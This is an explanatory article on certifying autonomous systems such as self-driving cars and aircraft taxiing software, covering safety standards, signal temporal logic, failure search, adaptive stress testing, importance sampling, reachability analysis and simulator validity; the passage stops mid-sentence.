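# Certifying Autonomous Systems with Interpretable Validation Evidence

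## What certification asks of an autonomous system

Certification is a formal decision by a public authority, or by a body it has accredited, that a system meets stated requirements. Airliners are certified before they carry passengers, and road vehicles go through similar processes, such as type approval and authorisation. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes certification as an audit in which the developer submits evidence and the certifying authority uses it to judge whether the design is fit for flight or use. Each design is certified once, however many units the factory then builds.

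The evidence is harder to produce for autonomous systems. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) defines autonomy as the capability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to a changing environment. By that definition, a thermostat or a lift is only automated, because a fixed control policy is enough to run it. A self-driving car, by contrast, has to interpret a street scene, model what other road users are doing, choose between goals that may conflict, and plan a path.

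An unprotected left turn illustrates all of this. In a country that drives on the right, an automated car has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no green arrow to hold the other cars back. The software must detect the oncoming vehicles, predict whether they will slow down, and either take a gap or wait for the next one. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) used this manoeuvre as a test scenario in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, and it helps explain most of the ideas below.

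### The basic terms

Dependability is the broadest property at stake. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define it as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Because the trust must be justified, a lucky record isn't enough. They list five attributes of dependability. For the turning car, availability means that the function is ready when the trip calls for it, and reliability means that it keeps working turn after turn. Safety is the absence of catastrophe for the people in and around the car. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the system, and maintainability means that engineers can repair and update it. A system can have some of these attributes without the others, as when a car that refuses every left turn is safe at that junction but useless.

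Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a cause, such as a training set with hardly any motorcycles. An error is a wrong state inside the system, such as a bad estimate of a motorcycle's distance. A failure occurs when the service itself goes wrong, such as when the car pulls out in front of the motorcycle. Many errors never become failures, for example because the motorcycle happened to be far enough away. A test that records only collisions will miss all of these errors.

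Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks that the system and the requirements themselves serve the intended use safely. In NASA's wording, verification answers "Was the end product realized right?" and validation "Was the right end product realized?" Suppose the requirement is that the car keeps two metres from any other vehicle while it crosses. Measuring the distance on a test track is verification, and finding out whether two metres is enough when the other vehicle is a fast motorcycle is validation. Verification alone is not enough because it can catch only failures to meet the specification. As Avižienis and colleagues point out, a service can also fail because the specification never described the function adequately.

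An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as road type, weather and speed. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, use a delivery drone to show why authorities care about the ODD. The drone must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and it could land on a delivery robot. The risk is low in a suburb, where the signal is good, but the same drone is more dangerous in a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal. The paper concludes that regulators should approve pairs of uses and contexts and keep revising the list, instead of setting a fixed test to pass, as they do now. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, reaches a similar position by analogy with the driving licence, which lets a person drive a car but not a motorcycle or a big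 truck.

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When that property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. In a safety case for the left turn, the claim might be that the car crosses oncoming lanes safely at every junction in its ODD, and the evidence might be simulation results and road tests.

### How conventional software earns approval

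Civil aviation has an unusually explicit certification method. Under the ARP4754 and ARP4761 guidelines, the manufacturer first works out how the failure of each function could affect the aircraft. The software then gets a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more the developer has to demonstrate under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

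Traceability is central to DO-178C. Suppose that a warning must sound whenever the landing gear is up below 500 feet. A programmer writes a line that compares the altitude with 500 and checks the gear. The developer's records link the requirement to that line and to the tests that exercise it, and they also link the line back to the requirement. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that links in both directions let the developer show that the code addresses every requirement and that every line is there for a reason.

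Structural coverage supports this by measuring how much of the code the tests have run. If tests derived from the requirements don't run some lines, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

The method gives the auditor an account of every part of the software, written so that someone who never met the programmers can follow it. This is a large part of why the method is so hard to give up, even though it does not prove that the software is safe.

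### What a learned component breaks

Unlike the landing gear check, a neural network that finds oncoming vehicles in camera images has no line of code corresponding to a requirement such as detecting any motorcycle within 80 metres. Its code is a generic routine for multiplying and adding numbers. Its behaviour comes from the weights, often millions of them, that training sets from example images.

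*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, concludes that developers can no longer use tracing to show that the implementation is complete. Tracing from code back to requirements also fails, which is arguably worse. Nobody can name the requirement that a given weight serves, so nobody can rule out by inspection that the network has learned something unwanted, such as a dependence on headlights. The survey warns that training can introduce unexpected behaviour which the usual activities neither measure nor prevent.

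Structural coverage also stops working for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. They report that the measure can no longer distinguish thorough testing from poor testing, even though they work for aerospace manufacturers, which would presumably welcome an easy measure.

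The problems start with the requirements, before the code. Engineers use machine learning to recognize motorcycles because they can't write down what a motorcycle looks like, so the training images supply what the written requirement leaves out. But if the images count as the specification, they define what is correct, and nobody can call them a bad sample. The developer needs a statement of intent that is independent of the data and can be used to judge it.

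A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, according to which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic", and then argues that repeating a test cannot verify a system whose output is non-deterministic by design. This common account of the problem is wrong, or at least careless, because the conclusion doesn't follow for most of the networks in question. The statistical step is inferring from test results whether the network meets the requirement. If the network finds the motorcycle in 9,990 of 10,000 test images, that supports an estimate of how often it will do so on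 the road, provided that the test images resemble the road, but it does not show that the requirement holds.

Existing standards can still accommodate some learned systems. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) treats the learned model as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed kind from which programmers write code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, where a failure does little harm, so the traceability problem does not arise. This approach works for an advisory function in a cockpit, but it does not help certify a car whose failure could kill someone.

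### The industry's own record of the gap

The aviation industry has documented these problems jointly. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a committee on artificial intelligence in 2019 with members from companies, authorities and universities. Its statement of concerns came out in 2021 as AIR6988 at SAE and ER-022 at EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the current software, hardware and system standards, assesses whether they fit the way developers build machine learning systems, and outlines what a new standard would need. EUROCAE published the same document as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) and describes it as a gap analysis.

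The committee later reduced the gap to three contrasts on one slide, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025):

| Conventional engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Works from knowledge, such as requirements and models | Works from data |
| People design the software for other people to explain and audit | People cannot directly understand the model's complex design |
| Source code traces to functional requirements | The machine produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs |

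Bezzecchi and colleagues report the document's conclusion that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own to provide adequate confidence. The committee wants to keep the existing standards and add a new one, ED-324/ARP6983, for the learned part. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

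There is broad agreement on what is missing, but a statement of concerns cannot establish what evidence should replace it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report from June, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Interpretable validation and interpretable systems

If nobody can understand how the component works, one option is interpretable validation, which means studying the component's behaviour and presenting the findings in a form that people can follow, such as a rule for when the system fails.

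Interpretable validation does not require an interpretable system. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) treats interpretability as an inherent quality of a system that is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand its output and the causal process behind it. A tester can instead treat the turning car as a black box, run it through thousands of traffic situations, and report, to invent an example, that it tends to fail when the oncoming driver first brakes and then speeds up. Anyone can understand that finding without knowing anything about the car's network. Conversely, an engineer could build the planner as a small, readable decision tree but test it so crudely that the only result is a pass rate.

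Kuznietsov and colleagues define "interpretable safety validation" more narrowly, as using an interpretable algorithm to generate adversarial behaviour by other road users. They place only five of the 84 publications in their review in this category, and judging by the review's own descriptions, just two of those fit the definition. The other three rely on attention maps, saliency maps or readable intermediate outputs. By either count, the field was tiny when they searched the literature in September 2023. The broader definition, which is based on the form of the results, suits certification better because a reviewer has to read the results and may never see the algorithm.

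The argument for requiring interpretable systems instead is that they offer the visible chain of causes that traceability used to provide. But Kuznietsov and colleagues concede that a system made only of readable parts can still be too large to follow. Sifakis and Harel also judge neural networks to be the best technology for perception, so banning them would reduce performance there. In practice, authorities may have no choice. *ROVER* (2025), a method for checking mobile robots against formal safety rules, assumes that certification increasingly involves black-box systems whose internal models regulators cannot inspect.

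### From requirement to decision

The validation pipeline is the series of steps that turns a safety requirement into evidence a reviewer can assess, then delivers that evidence to the authority. In the left-turn example, the system under test is the car's driving software. A disturbance is any change in the environment or the sensors that can affect the software, such as another driver braking.

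| Step | What happens | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Engineers state what must never happen, such as contact with another vehicle during the turn | A condition that a computer can check on every simulated run |
| Failure search | An algorithm varies the disturbances until the car violates the condition | Failing runs, ideally with an estimate of how likely they are |
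| Description | An algorithm looks for a rule that picks out a group of failures | A failure description, with a measure of how well it fits |
| Explanation | Analysts work out why a particular run went wrong | A suspected cause |
| Review | People outside the design team judge the rule, the cause and the tests | A judgement, including open doubts |
| Argument | Safety engineers connect the evidence to a claim about the whole ODD | An assurance case |
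| Decision | The authority approves, restricts or refuses | Permission to operate, with conditions |

The search runs in simulation because looking for collisions on a public road would be dangerous. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews the search algorithms. Ordinary search looks only for examples of failure, and any failing run will do. Corso and Kochenderfer instead search directly for a rule that describes disturbances that make the car fail. They write the rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities behave over time, such as "speed stays below 10 for the first two seconds". *ROVER* uses STL for the safety requirement, so a reader of STL evidence has to check whether a formula describes what the car must do or the disturbances that make it fail.

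Description and explanation are separate steps because testers can know when a system fails without knowing why. Tate illustrates this with a vehicle that hits a tree. It may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it as a tree, to register that trees are impassable or to plan a path around it, or it may have hit the tree to avoid something worse. Each cause calls for a different repair. Tate concludes that testers must measure the system's internal reasoning as well as its performance, which requires access that a regulator with a black box doesn't have. The developer usually has that access, so the explanation will often come from the party with the most to gain from approval.

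Real projects also don't follow the order in the table so neatly. When engineers find a failure in simulation, they go back and change the software. The changed car is a new system under test, so results from the old version don't automatically carry over.

A readable rule gives the authority a condition to act on, which a failure rate alone does not. If failures cluster in heavy rain, the authority can take heavy rain out of the ODD. But this works only for conditions that the car or its operator can detect in time and avoid. At the left turn, the dangerous condition may be what the oncoming driver does two seconds after the car has committed to turning, and the authority cannot exclude that in a permit. It would then have to forbid unprotected left turns, send the developer back to fix the software, or accept the risk.

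## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

A simulator can put an automated car through the same left turn thousands of times overnight. No one could watch that many runs, so software has to judge them, and engineers must write the safety requirement as a formula. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in this kind of testing: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. These tasks need different algorithms, and success at one may reveal very little about the others.

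### Writing the requirement as a formula

Signal temporal logic builds formulas from simple comparisons, such as "distance is less than 10". Engineers join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and add operators for time, chiefly "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the journal version of their survey, give two examples:

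- $\Diamond_{[0,100]}(d_{goal} < 10)$ means that at some moment in the next 100 seconds, the vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal.
- $\Box_{[0,\infty)}\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$ means that two aircraft are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment.

Without the deadline in the first formula, no test could show a violation, because a vehicle that hasn't arrived after an hour might still arrive later.

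A plain pass or fail gives a search algorithm little to work with, since a near miss and an uneventful run both pass. Robustness solves this by measuring the signed distance from violating the formula. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula, negative if the run violates it, and close to zero for a close call. To calculate it, the software takes the margin of each comparison, then the larger margin for "or" and the smaller for "and". "Eventually" takes the best moment of the run and "always" takes the worst. For the two aircraft this gives

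$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

Robustness is the maximum of the two margins because either kind of separation is enough to keep the aircraft safe. Suppose at the worst moment they are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically. The margins are 200 and −40, so the robustness is 200. At 450 and 80 feet, the margins are −50 and −20, so the robustness is −20, which indicates a violation.

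Robustness depends on the units. Corso and colleagues give the example of a formula that combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with an angle in radians. The engine speed will dominate, and the angle will have little effect on the search. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but only if they know the range of each one.

### Finding any failure

In falsification, the tester looks for a sequence of disturbances $x$ such that

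$$f(x) \notin \psi,$$

where $f$ is the simulation, including the car, and $\psi$ is the set of runs that satisfy the requirement. In the left turn, $x$ might list how hard the oncoming driver accelerates or brakes at every tenth of a second.

Simulated annealing is one of the simpler ways to search for such a sequence. It works by pushing the robustness $c(x)$ down:

1. Choose a random sequence $x$, simulate it and calculate $c(x)$.
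2. Change the sequence slightly to get $x'$, and simulate that.
3. If $c(x')$ is negative, stop and report the failure.
4. If $c(x')$ is lower than $c(x)$, continue from $x'$. If it is higher, continue from $x'$ with probability $\exp(-\beta(c(x') - c(x)))$, and otherwise keep $x$.
5. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

Step 4 sometimes accepts a change for the worse. With $\beta = 2$, a change that widens the gap between the cars from 3.0 to 3.5 metres has a 37% chance of being accepted. This lets the search escape dead ends, such as a sequence in which the oncoming car passes just ahead of the turning car and every small change widens the gap. Testers often adjust $\beta$ so that the algorithm accepts about half of the changes.

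The search can still get stuck, and failing to find a failure does not prove that none exists. With ten possible accelerations at each of 50 moments, there are $10^{50}$ sequences, and the algorithm tries only a tiny fraction of them. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies these methods to ships, therefore treats falsification as a way to find counterexamples, not as a proof of correctness.

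A search can also find failures that are too unrealistic to be useful. For example, the algorithm might find a crash in which the oncoming driver alternates between full throttle and full braking ten times a second. The crash does violate the formula, but nobody drives like that, and engineers could waste weeks on it.

### Finding the most likely failure

To avoid absurd crashes, the tester can ask for the failure with the highest probability:

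$$\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi.$$

Here $p(x)$ models how likely each sequence of disturbances is in real traffic. Engineers build it from data or expert judgement. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues argue that this question matters because developers of systems such as autonomous cars cannot eliminate every failure in complex surroundings.

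Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. The agent controls the disturbances:

1. The agent chooses the next disturbance, for example how hard the oncoming driver accelerates.
2. The simulator moves forward one time step, and the agent receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, the log-probability of that disturbance in the current state. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost it more.
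3. If the car fails, the run ends with no further penalty. If time runs out without a failure, the agent receives a large penalty $\lambda$.
4. The agent adjusts its strategy and starts a new run.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. The penalty has to be large because otherwise the agent would earn the most reward by choosing ordinary traffic and never causing a crash.

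AST does not need access to the simulator's internals. According to the Stanford AI Lab, Lee's team tested an aircraft collision avoidance system while controlling only the seed of the random number generator. An outside tester could work this way with a company that wants to keep its software secret.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests AST on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compares AST with ordinary random sampling and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far.

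| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Cloud computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | 2,000 | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 2.3 US cents |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 51.8 US cents |

The 94.6% is the share of runs in which a trained agent caused a crash, not the truck's failure rate. Although AST is designed to find likely failures, its collisions were far less likely than those of DiFS. Warner and colleagues also found mode collapse, in which the agent discovers one way to cause a crash and keeps repeating it. The agent even added noise that pushed the perceived position to the right before the collision, although only noise to the left helped to cause it.

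The penalty may be part of the explanation. When the team set it to 500 instead of 10,000 in preliminary tests, crashes fell from 96% to 45% of runs, but the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,465. A tester can therefore produce more crashes by raising the penalty, but with less realism.

Which failures count as likely also depends on the noise model. The team based its model on the sensors' accuracy requirement and did not measure real sensor noise. If real errors persist over several moments, a model that treats the error at each moment as independent will make these persistent errors look far rarer than they are.

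### What a failure-free test supports

An authority that has to accept some risk needs to know how large it is. The quantity to estimate is

$$P_{fail} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big],$$

which is the share of runs that fail when disturbances occur as often as they do in real traffic. The obvious method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws situations at random from $p$ and counts the failures.

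Estimating how often a system fails takes many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Testers need roughly 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred, which is about enough to reduce the typical error in the estimate to 10%. For still rarer events, *Safe Start* (2026) notes that the most likely estimate is zero.

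A count of zero does support a claim, though a limited one. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the failure rate is below $p$, the tester wants a system as bad as $p$ to have at most a $1-C$ chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

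For a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, the numerator is $\ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$ and the denominator is about $-0.000001$, so the tester needs 2,995,731 trials, or about 3 million. At 95% confidence, $3/p$ approximates the number of trials needed for a failure rate of $p$.

The same calculation applies to operating hours. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the order of magnitude that civil aviation expects for catastrophic failures, a developer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take a single vehicle about 340,000 years of continuous operation, or a fleet of 10,000 about 34 years.

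The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of one in a million or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the system is safe enough.

By this formula, the truck's 2,000 runs without a collision support a failure rate below about 1 in 670, for that one manoeuvre and that noise model. A rate of 1 in 670 would be far too high for a truck in daily traffic, so the zero in the table is weak evidence of safety. The survey by Corso and colleagues uses a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is correct but much looser. It would require about 1.8 trillion clean runs to support a rate of one in a million, compared with 3 million under this formula.

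This estimate assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3 million runs consist of 1,000 traffic situations, each repeated 3,000 times. If the car's software and the simulator always respond in the same way, the repeats add no information. The tester then has only 1,000 trials, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. Road tests have a similar problem when a hundred cars drive through the same snowstorm. The trials must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system, since 3 million runs in sunny weather don't measure how often the car fails in snow.

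The system must also stay the same during testing. If the car crashes in run 2,000,000 and the engineers fix the fault, they have to restart the count from zero unless they can show that the earlier runs still apply. This is awkward for developers who update their software every few weeks, because they can't repeat a billion hours of driving after each update, even if they can rerun a simulation overnight.

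The formula does not apply to runs from simulated annealing or AST, because those algorithms choose each run based on earlier ones. The Stanford AI Lab says more research is needed on how sure testers can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failure.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then correcting for it:

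1. Choose a new distribution $q$ in which failures are more common than in $p$.
2. Draw $N$ sequences of disturbances from $q$ and simulate them.
3. Give each failing run the weight $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, which is small if $q$ made that run much more common than it is in traffic.
4. Add up the weights and divide by $N$:

$$\hat{P}_{fail} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\notin\psi\}.$$

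Suppose one oncoming driver in 10,000 suddenly speeds up, and the turning car crashes in half of those cases. The true failure rate is 1 in 20,000. The tester makes half of the simulated drivers speed up and does 1,000 runs, so about 250 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, which is the real probability that a driver speeds up divided by the simulated probability. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Ordinary sampling would need 20,000 runs on average to produce one crash.

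The choice of $q$ can also ruin the estimate. Suppose the car also fails whenever it meets a motorcycle without lights, which happens once in 5,000 turns. This raises the true failure rate to 1 in 4,000. Nobody anticipated this failure when choosing $q$, which produces such motorcycles only once in 100,000 runs. If 100 testers each do 1,000 runs, about 99 of them will never see the motorcycle and will still report about 1 in 20,000. The other will see it once, with a weight of 20, and report about 1 in 50. The estimates are correct on average, even though each one is wrong.

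Testers can catch the hundredth case by looking for very large weights, but this check misses the other 99 because the missing failure leaves no trace in the data. As a partial remedy, Corso and colleagues mention combining the estimate with one from ordinary sampling. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly mixes some ordinary cases into $q$ so that every situation remains possible.

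In practice, an algorithm usually has to find $q$. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous ones (typically 1% to 20%), fits a new distribution to them, and repeats until the batch contains enough failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that the estimate becomes less stable when failures fall into several separate groups, like the drivers and motorcycles above. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), Lorek, Nowak and colleagues tested their method against several others and found that the others often became unstable or failed on such problems, particularly those with many variables.

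### What recent methods save

According to *Safe Start*, the number of runs that a good method needs grows only with the logarithm of how rare the failure is. If failures went from one in a thousand runs to one in a billion, such a method would need roughly three times as many runs, while ordinary sampling would need a million times as many.

Actual measurements are more modest and harder to compare:

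- *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) obtained accurate estimates for failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. Its advantage over two competing methods grew as failures became rarer.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested more than 300 rare events in language models, some with a probability of only one in a billion. They made the events more common by changing the model's weights, which a tester with a black-box car cannot do.

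*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that using fewer runs also makes it harder to judge how reliable the estimate is, and proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold with a limited number of runs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a certification test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site in Michigan, which took 936 hours of computing. Other vehicles in the simulation made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, and the team corrected for this with importance sampling. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

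Liu and colleagues report that the method speeds up testing by "orders of magnitude", but they tested it on a car that crashes every 330 miles, which is often enough that the method was hardly needed: an ordinary simulation would produce plenty of crashes. The method would matter for a car as good as a human driver, which would crash about once in 330,000 miles, and the experiment does not show how well it works for such a car.

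The team also gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by perception errors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased only if simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

But the test was good at finding faults. In one case, the car stopped permanently in a small roundabout after another vehicle edged into its path. The car got stuck only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers then fixed the bug.

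### Proving that a model cannot fail

Sampling can suggest that a failure is very unlikely, but it cannot show that no failure exists. Reachability analysis can show this for a mathematical model of the system. It calculates all the states the model could reach, rather than simulating one run at a time, and checks whether any of them is a failure.

Suppose the oncoming car is between 40 and 45 metres from the junction and travels at a constant speed of between 10 and 14 metres per second. After two seconds it has travelled between 20 and 28 metres, so it is between 12 and 25 metres from the junction. If the turning car has left the lane by then, they cannot collide. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many combinations of distance and speed. After three seconds the oncoming car could already be in the junction, so the proof no longer works.

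For more complicated models, the exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to calculate, so the software calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set includes no failures, the proof is valid. If it includes some, the system may still be safe, because those failures may be unreachable.

The analysis can also start from a failure and work backwards. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes the set of states from which the system will fail whatever it does. A car that is two metres from the oncoming lane and moving too fast to stop is in this set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

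The main limit is the size of the system. A method that divides each variable into 100 steps needs 10,000 cells for two variables and $10^{20}$ for ten, and a street scene has far more than ten. Neural networks make this worse. Corso and colleagues note that formal methods can verify some properties of small networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. *SMC-ES* (2026) describes a similar problem in controller design, where methods that scale to more variables give up the strict guarantee. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems*, for example, uses machine learning to approximate the unsafe set, so it provides a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

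A proof also applies only to what is in the model. If the model caps drivers' speed at 14 metres per second, the proof does not apply to a driver going 16. For now, reachability analysis seems most useful for small, well-understood parts, such as an emergency braking controller, while sampling seems more useful for the car as a whole. *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, covers both approaches within one framework.

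### VerifAI as a complete pipeline

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that connects most of these steps. The paper's example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. A possible requirement is that the aircraft must not be more than 2.5 metres off the line for more than 10 time steps.

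The pipeline works as follows:

1. Engineers describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. In the TaxiNet program, the time is between 6 am and 6 pm, it rains in a third of the runs, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centreline and points up to 30 degrees off course.
2. A search algorithm picks a scene. It can spread its choices evenly or use earlier results to look for failures.
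3. The flight simulator X-Plane produces the camera images, and TaxiNet steers.
4. A monitor checks the requirement and calculates the robustness. VerifAI uses metric temporal logic for this, a close relative of STL.
5. VerifAI stores the results in a table for analysis, and the search algorithm can use them to choose the next scene.

The search varies conditions such as rain and time of day instead of individual pixels. This keeps the number of variables small and gives each failure a description that people can understand. In an earlier study with Boeing, the VerifAI team found failures in TaxiNet, diagnosed their causes and retrained the network on synthetic images, which eliminated several of them.

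The results do not directly give a failure rate that an authority could use. The programmers chose to include rain in a third of the runs, and a desert airport would need a different proportion. Evenly spread scenes are also not independent random trials, so the formula for failure-free tests does not apply to them.

Torfah and colleagues instead use the table to train a monitor that runs on the aircraft and predicts TaxiNet's failures a few steps ahead, so that a human pilot or a simpler controller has time to take over. The monitor should use only information that the aircraft can measure reliably, such as the weather and the time of day, and not the camera images that may be causing the network's errors. An authority could then permit TaxiNet only while the monitor reports safe conditions, though it would first need evidence that the monitor gives warnings in time.

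## Showing that the simulator can be believed

Three million simulated left turns without a crash support a failure rate below one in a million, but only in the simulator. The real rate could be lower or far higher, depending on how the simulator differs from the road. Until someone has measured that difference, an authority has little reason to treat the simulated rate as evidence about a real car.

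*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. It distinguishes between false confidence, when a car passes a test in simulation that it would fail in reality, and false alarms, when it fails in simulation but would pass in reality. False confidence is more serious because it can get someone killed, whereas false alarms waste engineers' time.

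### Where simulators go wrong

The simulator's physics can be wrong. Suppose the simulated car clears the oncoming lane in 3.6 seconds, but the real car needs 4. An oncoming car at 14 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds, which is more than the length of most cars. A near miss in simulation could therefore be a crash on the road.

The sensor model can also be wrong, and looking at the images may not reveal the error. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a neural network can respond differently to a real and a synthetic image even when the two look alike.

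Other road users are harder to model because they react. Some simulators replay recorded traffic, so if the simulated car turns a second earlier than the car in the recording did, the other drivers don't respond. This may produce a crash that a real driver would have avoided by braking. Simulated drivers who always brake in time hide crashes that would happen on real roads.

Finally, the simulator can reproduce every turn accurately and still give the wrong failure rate, because engineers also have to assume how often each disturbance occurs. The earlier estimate of 1 in 20,000 assumed that one oncoming driver in 10,000 suddenly speeds up. If one in 2,000 does, the true rate is 1 in 4,000. Only data from real traffic can reveal this error, because on a test track the testers decide how often the other driver speeds up.

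### A bound on the total error

A single number can cover all four kinds of error. Call the full record of a run, with the position and speed of every vehicle at every moment, a trajectory. The simulator produces some trajectories more often than others, and so does the real world. The total variation distance between these two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

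$$d_{TV} = \sup_A \big| P_{real}(A) - P_{sim}(A) \big|.$$

Failure is one such event, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than the largest difference:

$$\big| P_{real}(\text{failure}) - P_{sim}(\text{failure}) \big| \le d_{TV}.$$

Suppose the simulated failure rate is one in a million, and engineers know only that the distance is below 0.01. The real rate is then below 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about 1%. This bound is 10,000 times the simulated rate, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the simulator. The bound is high because 1% of real turns might involve something that the simulator never produces, such as a low sun behind the oncoming car, and the autonomous car might crash every time.

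A smaller distance would help, but proving that it is small takes real driving. To rule out that the simulator is missing a situation that occurs once in a million turns, testers would need about 3 million real turns, by the same formula as for failure-free tests. With that many real turns, they could measure the failure rate directly, without the simulator.

The distance also counts differences that don't matter. If the simulator always puts the car one millimetre too far to the left, the real and simulated trajectories never coincide. The distance is then 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless even though the simulator is excellent.

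### Comparing only what the claim needs

For these reasons, engineers usually compare the simulator with reality only in the respects that affect a particular claim. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, compare only the outcomes of the runs. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most $\alpha$, then

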